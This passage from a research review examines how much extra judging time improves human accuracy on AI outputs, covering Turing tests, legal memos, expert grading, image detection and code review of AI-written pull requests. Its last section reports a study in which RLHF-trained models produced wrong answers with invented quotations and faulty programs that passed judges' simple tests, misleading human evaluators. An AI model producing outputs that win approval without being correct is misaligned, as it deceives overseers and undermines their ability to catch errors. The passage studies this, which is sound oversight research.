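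In a second experiment, with 479 people, the model received only seven of the ten facts and the people received all ten, so they could notice something that it lacked. Overall accuracy was between 61.0% and 61.9% in all three groups: 25 seconds without advice, about 18 seconds with advice, and a mix of 10 and 25 seconds with advice.

When the model was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction, people who had 25 seconds and no advice were right 61.8% of the time. Those who had 25 seconds and saw the model's wrong advice were right 37.5% of the time, about 24 points lower. With the advice and only 18 seconds, people were right 36.4% of the time, so the extra seven seconds improved accuracy by only about one point. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when people who saw the advice had 25 seconds and were also told that the model's confidence was low.

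The first experiment also shows how average accuracy can hide a useful effect of extra time. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and longer judging raises the share of its errors that people catch from 48% to 67% without affecting how they treat correct answers. Their overall accuracy then rises by only 1.9 percentage points, and a study with 60 participants would probably find no significant difference.

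### Two reasons for a flat stretch

Some of these curves are flat because judges find the decisive clue almost immediately. In Rahbariasl's experiment, accuracy on railway accidents was 85% with both 15-second and 60-second limits, and 79% with a limit in between, presumably by chance. An article about a train crash usually makes its subject clear in the headline or first few lines, so the judge gains little by reading on.

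Other curves are flat because judges need far more time to find the evidence than even the longest limit allows. This is the more likely explanation for the pilot by Parrish and colleagues. Suppose that judges with only the passage are 68% accurate after a minute of skimming, that a full reading would bring them to 91%, and that τ, the time constant of the curve, is 16 minutes, about as long as the passage takes to read. The second minute then adds only 1.4 points. The curve would look flat on a chart, even though the judges would still be 22 points below their accuracy after a full reading.

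If judges find the clue at once, an employer can shorten the time limit and save money. If the evidence is out of reach, a slightly longer limit won't improve accuracy, and the employer has to allow much more time or give the judges some kind of help. Accuracy in the flat stretch was 68% on a two-way choice, which leaves plenty of room for improvement and hints that the evidence was out of reach. But 68% may be the best anyone can do on a hard task.

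A simple test is to compare a short limit with a very long one and skip those in between. Researchers would randomly assign judges to 1 minute or 20 minutes on the same questions and keep them on each question until the time is up, as Rastogi and colleagues did. If accuracy stays the same, either 1 minute was already enough or no amount of time would be. If accuracy rises sharply, judges could not get to the evidence they needed in 1 minute.

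Detecting a rise from 68% to 91% takes about 45 independent judgements at each limit, or 16 hours of judging in all. Detecting the 1.4-point difference between one minute and two would take about 17,000 judgements at each limit, or 850 hours. For the QuALITY questions, Pang and colleagues have in effect already run the test, and accuracy rose sharply.

When long reviews are impractical, researchers can keep the time limit short and give judges the evidence. If accuracy rises, the judges had lacked time to find it themselves. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, excerpts raised accuracy by about five points, and the median judge took 15 seconds less. In Rahbariasl's experiment, judges with a 15-second limit and a one-paragraph excerpt were 72% accurate, the same as judges with a 60-second limit and the whole article, though small differences in this experiment could be due to chance.

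This shortcut is limited because some evidence does not fit into an excerpt. The answer to why a character changed her mind, for example, may depend on a dozen scattered remarks, and seeing three of them does not help a judge much. Parrish's judges still scored well below 91% with excerpts, partly because the writers had picked excerpts to support the wrong answer as well as the right one. Pang and colleagues gave language models about 300 words from each passage, selected by searching for the correct answer, and the best model reached only 78.3%.

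If accuracy stays low even with a long time limit and a good excerpt, time is probably not the problem. The gold label may be wrong, the judges may be making the same mistake, or the material may not contain the answer. For example, the ten facts about one student all suggested a pass, but the student failed.

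## Reviews lasting from ten minutes to several hours

Judges who have twenty minutes or two hours can read everything, look things up and recheck the doubtful parts. How much more accurate this makes them on AI outputs is mostly unknown, because the typical study records only one verdict, at the end of the review, and few studies measure accuracy at more than one time in this range. Some of the longest reviews also have no gold label, so their accuracy can't be measured. Reviews of human work, such as papers submitted to journals, have a longer history and better records.

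Measuring accuracy at even one review length is expensive. The 20-minute study by Recchia and colleagues, in which freelancers checked an AI's answers online, took roughly 1,700 hours of judging and $89,000 in basic pay. The closest thing to an accuracy curve for longer reviews comes from a study that measured reviewers at checkpoints. Their AUROC was 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after 60 and 0.59 after 90, but the interval for the change included zero.

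### Twenty minutes of research into an AI's answer

Each question in the 20-minute study had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or the artificial language Lojban. Recchia and colleagues reworded or wrote the questions so that pasting them into a search engine would not reveal the answers, and they banned chatbots. They told the judges that the AI, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the judges also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

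Judges' belief in the right answer rose at both steps. In the group without suggestions, the average judge started about 53% sure of the right answer, rose to about 63% after reading what the AI wrote, and finished at about 79% after the research. These percentages are converted from the researchers' averages, which were in log-odds. On the log-odds scale, about two-thirds of the increase came during the research.

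Despite this gain over 20 minutes, final accuracy was only 74% in that group and 73% in the group with suggestions, no better than the 75% a judge would have scored by approving every answer.

During the research, judges in both groups became more confident in the AI's wrong answers, even in the second round of the study, when they could earn $15 for each correct answer on top of the basic $17.50. Over the whole review, they moved towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, but they moved further when it was right, so the research did give them some ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

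The judges' overall accuracy limits how many of the AI's errors they can have caught. If they accepted 90% of its correct answers, an accuracy of 74% means they rejected only 26% of its wrong ones, a false approval rate of 74%.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that judges became more confident in a whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. One question, for example, asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two sentences differ in a single word, so the meaning of that word settles the question. The AI's answer went through the sentence piece by piece, starting with the phrase for "at the funeral", which is identical in both versions. A judge could spend ten minutes confirming that phrase and become more confident in the answer without learning which translation is better.

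In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people spent about seven minutes per question chatting with a weaker AI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, again short of the 75% that the model scored alone. The difference between 71% at seven minutes and 74% at twenty could have several causes, because the judges, the AI model and the source of information changed along with the time.

In the seven-minute experiment, judges who first read AI-written arguments for both options were more accurate when the AI was wrong than judges who went straight to the chat. Both groups had roughly the same amount of time. Recchia and colleagues recommend that future studies test whether more time makes judges better or worse when they start out believing the wrong answer. They couldn't test this themselves because they didn't assign judges different amounts of research time.

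### Missing knowledge

One explanation Recchia and colleagues offer for why accuracy stopped at 74% is that the topics were too specialised for 20 minutes of searching to make up for what the judges didn't know. In the second round they told judges that they could take longer than 20 minutes, but few did, and accuracy in the group without suggestions was 74% in both rounds. Some judges may have stopped because they thought they had the answer, and others because they had run out of ideas about where to look. Judges who can't tell whether a web page about hearsay applies to their case gain little from finding more pages.

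Ten other people answered the questions using only web search, without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, with scores from 50% to 90%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 judges who saw the AI's answers. If all ten had been equally skilled, the best score on 48 questions would have been about 83% by luck, so these two were probably better researchers than the rest. The plateau on these questions therefore depends on who is judging, and a group selected for research skill might have levelled off 15 points higher.

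Scores among judges who saw the AI's answers were much closer together. In the group without suggestions, the standard deviation was 4 points. If each judge had a 74% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others, luck would produce a standard deviation of about 6. The smaller spread suggests that judges made the same errors, probably on the questions the AI got wrong. Adding more judges of the same kind would not remove these errors.

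### Legal documents

Professional work is harder to score because two competent lawyers can disagree about which of two memos is better. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore told Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". They then asked 51 lawyers to compare the results, and counted a lawyer as correct for preferring the document from the higher level.

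The instructions encouraged lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each verdict, and the median comparison took 1.9 minutes. The lawyers preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers split the evaluations at the median time, accuracy was 64.9% in the faster half and 70.8% in the slower half. The lawyers chose their own pace, so the six-point difference may come from the extra time or from careful lawyers being both slower and more accurate.

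Other evaluations in the same study took longer and were less accurate. When lawyers scored each document against a checklist written by legal experts, the median time was 4.7 minutes, but the scores ranked the higher-level document first only 54.2% of the time. Slower scorers were about as accurate as faster ones (54.4% against 53.7%). Both documents earned the same points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual checklist items, so the lawyers were spending much of their time on items that did not distinguish the documents.

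The 66.9% is also hard to interpret because the higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who simply preferred longer documents would have looked like an excellent judge. Yang and colleagues tested this by having the AI rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the "excellent" ones. Twelve of the lawyers then rejudged 300 of their earlier pairs, and the share of verdicts for the "excellent" document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

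To estimate how much length had contributed, the researchers assumed that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, which leaves Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length, and on documents of equal length they would have been right about 57% of the time. The researchers do not attribute all of that association to bias, because a longer legal memo may cover more of the issues, and the rewritten documents may have been better.

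The difference between senior and junior lawyers raises another doubt about the labels. Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice preferred the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have been worse judges, or an AI told to be "excellent" may produce what a junior lawyer thinks excellent work looks like. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

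### Comparisons that take an hour or more

The largest collection of judgements from reviews lasting hours comes from OpenAI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had AI models produce the spreadsheet, slide deck or report required by each of 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a human professional's, without labels showing which was which.

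Experts took over an hour on average to make a comparison, and 109 minutes the first time they graded a particular task. That is more than a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional needed to do the task from scratch. First gradings probably took longer because the expert had to read the request and the reference files first. This reading time is the t0 of the time–accuracy formula, which is a fraction of a second for a picture and may be half an hour for work like this.

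Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI collected three attempts per model at each task and asked three experts to grade each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or at least around 2,000 hours of expert time. Because the tasks have no gold label, the study can't measure how accurate the experts were in the time they took. It instead reports how often they agreed with each other, which was 71% of the time. When other experts re-rated cases where GPT-5 had lost to the human professional, 23% of the new ratings favored GPT-5's version.

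### Agreement is not accuracy

It is easy to read "71% agreement" as something like "71% accuracy". The two are related, but only under assumptions that may be false.

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the experts agreed 71% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their accuracy could have been about 82%.

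Without that assumption, agreement gives only an upper limit on accuracy. If two judges disagree on 29% of the comparisons, one of them must be wrong each time, which costs them an average of 14.5% each. Their average accuracy can't be above 85.5%, but it could be as low as 14.5%, because they might be wrong together on everything they agree about. (This treats each comparison as a choice between two, although GDPval also had ties.)

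*JudgmentBench* offers a useful check on the formula because it has both agreement data and labels. Two lawyers comparing the same two quality levels on the same task agreed 55.3% of the time. According to the formula, independent judges who agree that often should be right 66% of the time, and the lawyers were right 66.9% of the time. The two figures are close even though the lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents.

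Agreement would fail badly as a measure of accuracy if every lawyer always chose the longer document. They would agree on every pair, but they would be right on 99.3% of the original pairs and none of the rewritten ones.

More time can raise accuracy while lowering agreement. If ten judges check a financial report with one wrong figure in an appendix, all ten might approve it after five minutes, so agreement is 100% and accuracy is zero. After an hour, five of them might have found the mistake. Accuracy would then be 50%, but only 20 of the 45 possible pairs of judges would agree, or 44%. A researcher who measured only agreement would conclude that the extra time had made the judges worse.

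The same confusion can affect automated graders. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI model to imitate the experts' comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other, which makes it a reasonable substitute for an expert. But if the experts overrate attractive slides, a grader that also overrates them will agree with the experts more often than one that doesn't.

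### Longer conversations with an AI

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with an unseen partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Extra time should be more likely to improve accuracy here than in reviews of a document, because the judge can use it to ask new questions and get new evidence.

The best-known recent result comes from five-minute games. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk to a person and an AI system at the same time and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges were right in only 27% of games, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

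Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with 15 minutes per game. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes their results and adds a new experiment with no time limit.

| Time per game | AI system | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 27% |
| 7 minutes | ChatGPT-4 | 9 of 10 |
| 15 minutes | GPT-5 with a persona | 41% |
| 15 minutes | LLaMA-3.1-405B with a persona | 44% |
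| No limit (median 12 minutes) | GPT-4-Turbo | 36 of 37 |

The table doesn't show that more time helps, because the AI system also changed. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in the 15-minute games because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model, and Temtsin and colleagues point out that either change could explain the rise from 27% to 41%.

LLaMA is the only system tested at both lengths. Judges identified it 44% of the time after 15 minutes. In the five-minute games, the judges were either students or workers from the recruitment site Prolific, and at least one of these groups must have identified LLaMA at least 50% of the time, because GPT-4.5 was the only system that both groups identified less than half the time. However, the 15-minute judges all came from Prolific, and Prolific workers had done worse than students against GPT-4.5 (24% correct, against 31%), so accuracy against LLaMA among Prolific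 workers alone could easily have improved with more time. The 15-minute study also divided 396 games among several systems. With four or more systems and an even split, each percentage has a margin of error of 10 points or more.

Temtsin and colleagues think that short time limits may explain why AI systems have done so well in earlier tests. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly argues that longer conversations give judges more evidence, and cites the seven-minute test in the table. With only ten games, though, nine correct answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56% and nearly 100%.

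The untimed experiment is more careful, but its AI may have been easier to spot. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences, while Jones and Bergen had their AI play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Temtsin's judges also practised beforehand and sat in a supervised room, whereas the five-minute Prolific judges took part online. Any of these differences could have affected accuracy more than the extra time.

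In the untimed experiment, game length did not predict whether the judge was right. This is weak evidence against an effect of time, because the judges made only one mistake in 37 games against the AI. In an older study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), judges became only very slightly more accurate as conversations got longer, but the systems tested were far less capable than today's.

Temtsin and colleagues also ran the party game on which Alan Turing based his test, in which a man and a woman both claim to be the woman. These judges had no time limit either, and they took a median of 24 minutes, twice as long as the judges who were looking for a machine. They were right in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is not significantly different from guessing. They probably kept asking questions because the answers weren't helping them decide, and a stranger's text messages may reveal little about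 the sender's sex.

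## Judges who choose their own pace

In the untimed Turing tests, the judges who took longer were right less often, probably because they had the harder question. Most judging outside the laboratory is also self-paced. People look until they are satisfied or fed up, and a computer logs the time. These logs are easy to collect and range from seven-second glances at pictures to code reviews of unknown length, but they can hide an effect of time or make one appear where there is none.

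### How pooled times mislead

Suppose judges check equal numbers of easy and hard items. They spend 10 seconds on each easy item and get 90% right, and they spend 40 seconds on each hard item and get 60% right. Suppose also that doubling the time on any item would add 5 percentage points to accuracy. Going from 10 to 40 seconds doubles the time twice, so it would add 10 points.

| | At 10 seconds | At 40 seconds |
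|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 90% (in the log) | 100% |
| Hard items | 50% | 60% (in the log) |

A researcher who has only the log sees accuracy fall from 90% to 60% as judging time increases, an apparent loss of 15 points per doubling of time, when each doubling actually adds 5 points. An employer who believed that extra time lowers accuracy might impose a 10-second limit, which would reduce accuracy on the hard items to the level of guessing and overall accuracy from 75% to 70%.

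Sorting the items by difficulty fixes this example but not the general problem, because judges decide when to stop. Suppose many people search the same fake image for a flaw that takes 10 seconds to find on average. Those who find it stop and answer correctly, and those who haven't found it after 20 seconds give up and guess. About 93% of the answers are right. If everyone had to stop after 10 seconds, only about 82% would be, so the extra time helps. Yet in the log, every answer given before 20 seconds is right, while those given at 20 seconds are right only half the time, because they come from people who didn't find the flaw.

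Differences between judges can produce the opposite illusion, that extra time improves accuracy. In a group of 100 judges, 20 might click at random after 2 seconds and get 50% right. The other 80 take about 10 seconds per item, get 75% right, and would do no better with 20 seconds. If a researcher splits the answers at the median time, the faster half contains all the random clickers and scores 65%, while the slower half scores 75%. That 10-point gap comes entirely from the random clickers.

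Pooling different kinds of question has a similar effect. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2017), crowd workers judged web pages for relevance to a search, either by grading one page on a three-step scale or by choosing the better of two. The median time was 19.6 seconds for a single page and 25.3 seconds for a pair. Agreement between workers, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.17 for single pages and 0.50 for pairs. If all these judgements were pooled, the longer ones would be more reliable. But workers took longer over pairs because they had two pages to read, and on average they spent less time on each page (17 seconds, against 24). They probably agreed more often because picking the better of two pages is easier than grading one.

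### When slower answers were right more often

In two self-paced studies of AI output, slower answers were more accurate. The web game in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* showed people 20 pictures of men and women per session and asked whether each was a photograph or AI-generated. The 165 players completed 233 sessions, took 7.3 seconds per picture on average and were right 53.8% of the time. The quickest answers were close to guessing, and accuracy rose with time. The response-time curves for correct and wrong answers cross at about 15 seconds. The paper concludes from this that people have to inspect a picture carefully to do better than chance.

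That reading is doubtful. The chart plots densities, which normally show how each type of answer is spread over time, regardless of how many there are. If so, accuracy at the crossing point equals the overall average of 53.8%, not 50%. The arithmetic also makes a 15-second threshold unlikely. Suppose one answer in eight took longer than 15 seconds, which is plausible given the average of 7.3. If all the quicker answers were no better than guessing, the slow ones would have to be right 80% of the time to bring the average up to 53.8%. Few judges could do that with these pictures, because the researcher had generated several versions of each fake and kept the most realistic.

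The share of correct answers ranged from 26% to 87% across pictures. If people spend longer on difficult pictures, that should lower the accuracy of slow answers, so the rise in accuracy with time is mild evidence that looking longer helps. The randomised experiment by Kamali and colleagues makes this more believable, because accuracy on fakes rose by 10 points when viewing time increased from 1 to 20 seconds. But players with high scores also took longer over the whole session, so some of the apparent benefit of time may come from careful people being better at spotting fakes.

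Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, report a larger difference over longer times. They showed 504 people short news texts, some true and some false, and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one and whether it was real news. Half of the 2,438 judgements took 34 seconds or less.

| | Up to 34 s | More than 34 s |
|---|---|---|
| Human or machine? | 47.8% correct | 56.4% correct |
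| Real or fake news? | 67.3% correct | 74.1% correct |

Each half contains about 1,200 judgements, so the 8.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, or somewhat more because the same people answered several times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Loth and colleagues still call the comparison exploratory because they did not test it in a way that accounts for repeated answers from one person.

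Accuracy on the human-or-machine question may also be misleading because nearly all the texts may have come from AI. The paper's counts of judgements for each AI model add up to 2,355 of the 2,438. If these counts are complete, about 97% of the judgements concerned machine-written text, and a judge who answered "machine" every time would have been almost always right. Accuracy would then mostly measure how often people answered "machine", and the slower judges might only have been more suspicious. The two halves average 52%, but elsewhere the paper reports that people identified 58.4% of AI texts, which is too high to fit that average if nearly all the texts came from AI. The comparisons may rest on different subsets of the data.

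This objection applies less to the real-or-fake result, but other differences could explain it. Longer texts take longer to read and may contain more clues. People may also speed up as they answer more questions. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% in a person's first ten answers to 60.9% in answers 21 to 30. If later answers were also quicker, tiredness would account for some of the accuracy gap between fast and slow answers. Even the decline is uncertain. People gave fewer than five answers on average, so those who reached a twenty-first were a small and unusual group.

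### When they were not

In *Warning*, the 2023 study of fake speech, 529 people each judged 20 clips or pairs of clips and could replay them as often as they liked. The correlation between the time each person took over the whole task and their number of correct answers was 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers conclude that spending more time does not improve performance, although a correlation of that size among so many people is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018).

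The correlation between time spent and accuracy may still have nothing to do with careful listening. The p-value is consistent with an analysis of all 529 people together, some of whom heard single clips while others heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence. People with pairs had twice as much to listen to and were right 86% of the time, compared with 70% for single clips, so pooling the two groups could create a small positive correlation even if time made no difference. But the recorded time also included rating one's confidence and typing a reason for each answer, which would make a real effect harder to detect, so the result is very weak evidence either way.

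The number of replays is closer to a measure of listening time. Its correlation with accuracy was tiny but negative (−0.05), as one would expect if people replay the clips they are unsure about.

Parrish and colleagues also found no correlation between average time and accuracy among crowd workers who skimmed long stories. The time limit and pay both encouraged haste, so the workers' averages probably fell within a narrow range around a minute, which would make a relationship with accuracy hard to detect.

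Judges can also speed up as they work. In *Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024), programming teachers read a beginner's unfinished code and then chose repeatedly between two hints for the student, some written by AI models and some by experienced teachers. The typical first choice took about 75 seconds and the second about 50. Over the rest of the 31 choices, the time fell gradually from about 40 seconds to about 20.

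Teachers also took longer over longer hints, but not in proportion to their length. They took 28 seconds when the two hints totalled 100 words and 46 seconds when they totalled 500. Each extra 100 words therefore added 4 or 5 seconds, although reading 100 words at an ordinary pace takes 25. The teachers must have skimmed the long hints or recognised them from earlier rounds. They spent more time on long pairs, but much less time per word.

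There is no correct answer to which hint is better, so Brown and colleagues measured how well each teacher's choices fitted those of the others. Teachers who worked faster were not detectably less consistent with the others (p = 0.693). But a sample of only about 35 teachers would usually miss a correlation weaker than about 0.33. Measuring agreement would also miss an error the teachers shared, such as a common preference for the shorter hint.

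### Slow answers as a warning sign

*Time to Judge Relevance as an Indicator of Assessor Error* (Smucker and Jethani, 2012) uses the time people take over relevance judgements as a clue to which are wrong, treating slower ones as more suspect. This is consistent with the evidence that extra time helps. In the worked example above, slow verdicts are wrong four times as often as fast ones, even though every extra second improves them.

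An employer can use this pattern without knowing what causes it. In that example, the slow half of the verdicts contains 80% of the errors, so having a second judge check only those covers most of the mistakes for half the price of rechecking everything. Telling judges to work faster because of this pattern would be a mistake.

The right time threshold for a second check depends on who is judging. In a crowd with many random clickers, fast verdicts are the suspicious ones. In the image game, too, the fast answers were closer to guessing, so paying for a second check of the slow ones would have been a poor use of money. An employer would have to compare a sample of fast and slow verdicts with gold labels before using response time to decide which to recheck. Judges who learned that slow verdicts get a second check might also hurry, which would make response time less informative and their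 judgements less accurate.

### Code review at work

Software developers who check AI-written code also choose their own pace. A developer submits a change as a pull request, colleagues can comment on it and approve it, and someone then merges it into the program. If the change causes trouble, a developer can revert (undo) it. Company and public records contain millions of these events, but they seldom show how long a reviewer spent reading, and they have no gold label for whether the approval was correct, so researchers use comments, approvals and reverts as substitutes.

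Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public GitHub code from 224 organisations that develop AI. In early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, human reviewers left about four comments per thousand changed lines. In the nine months to June 2026, the rate was 46% of that on pull requests with no detectable AI involvement and 36% on those with it. The first group probably includes a good deal of AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace.

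The share of these pull requests that received any human review hardly changed, staying near 80% for those without detected AI. Someone who tracked only whether a review took place would therefore have seen little change. The share was much lower for 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of pull requests, and was under a third by 2026.

Reviewers can leave fewer comments per line without putting in less effort. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as many lines in spring 2026 as in early 2024, so if reviewers left 46% as many comments per line, they left about 30% more comments in total on that person's work. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall rate, but it suggests that reviewers were spreading a similar or larger effort over far more code. Machine-generated files, which count towards the lines but rarely need comment, may also have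 lowered the comment rate, as may automated reviewers that dealt with minor faults first. These figures don't measure the time spent per line, which has probably fallen.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

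| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found no problems, but it seems unlikely that reviewers with twice the work also had twice the time. An automated reviewer doesn't necessarily free up people's time either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers of open-source projects handled about 14% more comments per pull request, and 10% more pull requests, after their projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer.

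The time a pull request takes to go through is a poor measure of the time someone spends reading it, because most of it may be waiting. Studies also conflict on whether AI-written pull requests go through faster. At He's company, they took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developer. In open-source projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five AI agents it studied merged faster on average than people's did, although those from four of the agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that developers may give some agents simpler tasks, so the comparison may again mix easy and hard items. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that work by people using AI merged quickly, but 79% of their merged pull requests had received no outside review or comment, so independent reviewers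 may have spent no time judging most of those.

### Why a flat revert rate proves little

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, and it declined slightly across the company. Thinner review may still have let through more errors, because a revert happens only if the code is defective, the reviewer misses the defect, someone notices it later, and that person decides to undo the change instead of patching it. A shift at one of these steps can cancel out a shift at another.

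The figures in this example are invented.

| | Pull requests | Defective | Approved despite defect | Reverted later | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 40% |
| After: review as good as before | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 40% |
| After: worse review, fewer defects noticed later | 2,000 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 70% |
| After: worse review, cleaner code | 2,000 | 57 | 40 | 10 | 70% |

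The revert rate is about 0.5% in every row. In the third row, reviewers miss far more mistakes and the product has many more undiscovered bugs. This could easily happen when developers no longer read most of the code, because fewer people know what it is supposed to do. In the last row, reviewers are equally careless but the AI makes fewer mistakes, so the product is no worse. An employer would want to know which of these two rows matches their situation before cutting review time further.

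He and colleagues make most of these reservations themselves, and claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. They also looked for repairs and found that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring. Over the whole period, though, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The company's records don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Much of the AI-written code had also been in use for less than six months, because its share rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026.

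## Experiments that fix the time and change the output or the help

Records of code review can't isolate the effect of AI-written code, because too much else changed at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can keep the task and time limit the same and change only the output or the help. The experiments in this section mostly gave judges between 45 seconds and ten minutes per item. The same judges did much worse on one model's answers than on another's, and some kinds of help made judges more accurate while others only made them more confident. A time–accuracy curve therefore describes accuracy on a particular kind of output, judged with a particular interface.

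### What a single time limit can show

Help can make accuracy rise faster towards the same plateau, or it can raise the plateau. In an invented example, accuracy without help rises from 50% towards a plateau of 80%, with a time constant τ of 3 minutes. One tool halves τ, and another raises the plateau to 91% without changing τ.

| Judging time | No help | Faster rise | Higher plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
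| 1 minute | 59% | 65% | 62% |
| 3 minutes | 69% | 76% | 76% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 80% | 91% |

An experiment with a 3-minute limit would find the tool that speeds judges up and the tool that raises their accuracy plateau equally good. For an employer who allows 15 minutes, the first adds nothing, while the second adds 11 points. Similarly, when outputs are harder to judge, extra time restores accuracy only if the difficulty slows judges down without lowering their plateau.

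Help can also raise judges' confidence without changing their accuracy. The curve of accuracy against time then stays the same, but judges who choose their own pace will probably stop earlier.

None of the experiments below assigned judging times at random, so we have to use how long people took and which errors they missed to guess, in part, which of these effects each experiment found.

### Outputs trained to win approval

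Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train two small language models, one to answer questions about QuALITY passages and one to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes to judge each answer, which came with an argument for it, and 10 minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers hired 65 people and kept the 45 who did best in a trial round, dropping in particular those who agreed with whatever the model claimed.

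The researchers needed an automatic substitute for human approval during training. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. For answers, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two AI replies.

| Output and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
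|---|---|---|
| Answers, verdicts on similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Answers, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The training barely made the models more correct, but it made their mistakes much more convincing. In the first row, judges choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

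The judges put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on answers in both cases, and on programs they took slightly longer afterwards (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two answer experiments and for nine of the ten judges of programs.

Greater willingness to approve could explain the rise in wrong verdicts on programs, but not all of the rise on the first kind of answer. For programs, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the new errors were approvals of faulty programs. For the first kind of answer, wrong verdicts rose by 15.6 points but approvals by only 6.0, so the judges must also have rejected more right answers, by about 5 in every 100 answers judged.

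The scoring may exaggerate the rise in false approvals, because judges rated their confidence on a five-point scale and the researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection. A judge who was unsure about a wrong answer was therefore scored as correct, then as incorrect if a better argument led them to approve it. Some of the increase may come from judges who had never spotted the error. But judges also became completely confident in wrong answers more often, which is more than a change in how they resolved doubts.

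Wen and colleagues chose the reward for programs after a pilot in which judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, whereas before training they typically failed the first one. In one published example, a program passed four of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. If the judge's tests had been a random sample of the official tests, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing all four.

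A fifth simple test would probably not have helped that judge much. Accuracy seems to level off at a lower point for anyone who keeps checking the same way, though a judge who used extra time to try large or awkward inputs might still find the bug. Reading the code had also become less useful, because the faulty programs were more tangled and had fewer clearly separated parts.

For answers, a slower rise in accuracy seems more likely. Before the training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. One defended answer A at the start and answer B at the end, so a judge could reject it without opening the passage. After the training, the arguments were more consistent and their evidence, some of it invented, was more convincing. To expose a false quotation, a judge had to search the passage, which was far too long to read in the three minutes allowed. A judge who had read the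 whole passage would presumably do much better, but nobody in the experiment had that long.

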